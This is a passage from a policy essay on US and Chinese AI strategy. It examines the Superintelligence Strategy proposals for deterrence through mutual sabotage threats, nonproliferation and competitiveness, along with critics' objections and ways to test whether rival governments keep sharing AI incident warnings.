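The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Chinese officials blamed the new restrictions on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as Xi's best option. If she is right, when a government's agencies hold different frames, a rival can court the officials it finds friendly and wait for them to win the argument at home. The rival then has less reason to bargain with the government as a whole.

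### A strategy that combines all three frames

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known deliberate attempt to combine the frames. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before becoming Meta's chief AI officer. They identify three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control. In response, they propose policies of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

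Deterrence is the most original part. A state that tries to build superintelligence first might lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or might succeed and use it to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or disable their infrastructure. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether they fear an accident or defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to threaten sabotage, from quietly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

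A threat of sabotage wouldn't stop terrorists, so nonproliferation is supposed to keep dangerous AI away from them. Governments would track advanced chips as they track nuclear material, laboratories would protect their model weights from theft, and AI companies would detect and block malicious users.

Competitiveness covers almost everything an official who holds the asset frame would want. A state should make its own advanced chips so that it doesn't depend on Taiwan, and adopt AI in its armed forces and economy. Hendrycks and colleagues also call for laws for AI agents and measures against the disruption caused by automation.

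The parts are compatible because each addresses a different actor. States may compete over factories and drones, but the threat of sabotage discourages a bid for total dominance. The two superpowers can still cooperate against terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Critics, among them analysts at RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. One objection is that a nuclear attack is hard to miss, while a training run for superintelligence may look like one for the next commercial chatbot. A nervous government could sabotage the wrong project or notice the right one too late. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making data centres more transparent and expect spies to supply the remaining information. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence doesn't need perfect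 information. They proposed watching for AI systems that develop better AI systems with little human help. This is a more specific warning sign, but laboratories automate their research gradually, so governments would still have to agree on how much automation is too much.

Sabotage may also do too little, because it only delays a project, whereas nuclear retaliation destroys a country. If country A is six months from its goal and country B is twelve months away, an attack that delays A by three months still leaves it three months ahead. B would need a second attack to draw level, and A would be expecting it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage, and B could keep attacking, but repeated attacks look more like an undeclared war than a stable balance.

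A missile strike on data centres could escalate, because a state with nuclear weapons might not treat it as a limited act. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond, and build data centres far from cities. Remote sites would save lives in a strike, but could also make one more tempting. They also recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the case is better evidence that leaders consider preventive attacks than that threatening one works.

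The parts also conflict somewhat. Good protection against theft makes it harder for a rival to see what a laboratory is doing, but deterrence depends on the rival seeing it. An inspector might be able to check how a data centre is being used without access to the weights, but nobody has shown that this would satisfy a suspicious government. Similarly, a rival may see a new chip factory as the start of a bid for dominance, even if the country building it calls it ordinary competitiveness.

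Hendrycks and colleagues are most convincing when they explain why states that disagree about the danger might still want to stop the same project. It is much less clear whether those states could stop it safely.

### Whether the combination makes sense

A government that races against a rival may destroy the trust it needs to reduce a risk they share. If new American chip restrictions come between a speech on cooperation and a summit, a Chinese official has some reason to think that American warnings about AI are a tactic. Trump has the same suspicion about Beijing, and suspicion alone can ruin an agreement, as it does in the hypothetical race between two states.

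Earlier disputes support this worry. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither quarrel was about the risk that the channel or the talks were meant to reduce.

Combining the frames can also be a sensible hedge. An official who doesn't know how dangerous AI is, or what China would do with a lead, can compete in case rivalry matters most and prepare for accidents in case they matter more. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, while both were building more missiles. Rivals can warn each other without much trust, because the country that receives a warning can check its own systems.

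These two views conflict less than they seem to, since they fit different policies. Rival governments can keep an incident channel open during a race because each side benefits from warnings even while it tries to win. But a government can't keep to a limit on training while building the largest models as fast as possible. Nearly all of Bessent's plans were, like an incident channel, compatible with a race.

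A more cynical view is that officials talk about every frame but act on the one with the budget. On this view, Commerce's power over exports matters more than Treasury's talks with China. Spending is an imperfect guide to officials' priorities, though, because a measure like a hotline costs very little. The aims they give up when two conflict seem to be a better guide.

Neither government had to make that choice in November. Washington imposed its restrictions, and Beijing complained but still held the summit. This is mild evidence that racing doesn't rule out all cooperation, though the leaders' new promises required little of them.

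A more useful test would be an incident that is embarrassing or costly to report. The three views predict different behaviour.

| View | When a warning would reveal a weakness | After new chip restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Racing destroys trust | Governments share it only while relations are good | Warnings stop or arrive late |
| Combining frames is hedging | Governments share it, but leave out what a rival could copy | Warnings continue |
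| The frame with the budget wins | Governments keep it to themselves | Little changes, because they were sharing only harmless news |

American officials could collect some of this evidence themselves once developers start reporting incidents to the government. If companies reported 20 serious incidents in a year and Washington passed 15 of them to Beijing at a steady rate through two rounds of chip restrictions, that would support hedging as the explanation. If it passed on all 15 before the first round, the damage to trust would be a better explanation. If it passed on only the three that newspapers had already covered, the budget would be a better explanation. Outsiders would need the dates as well as the totals, and neither government has promised to publish them.
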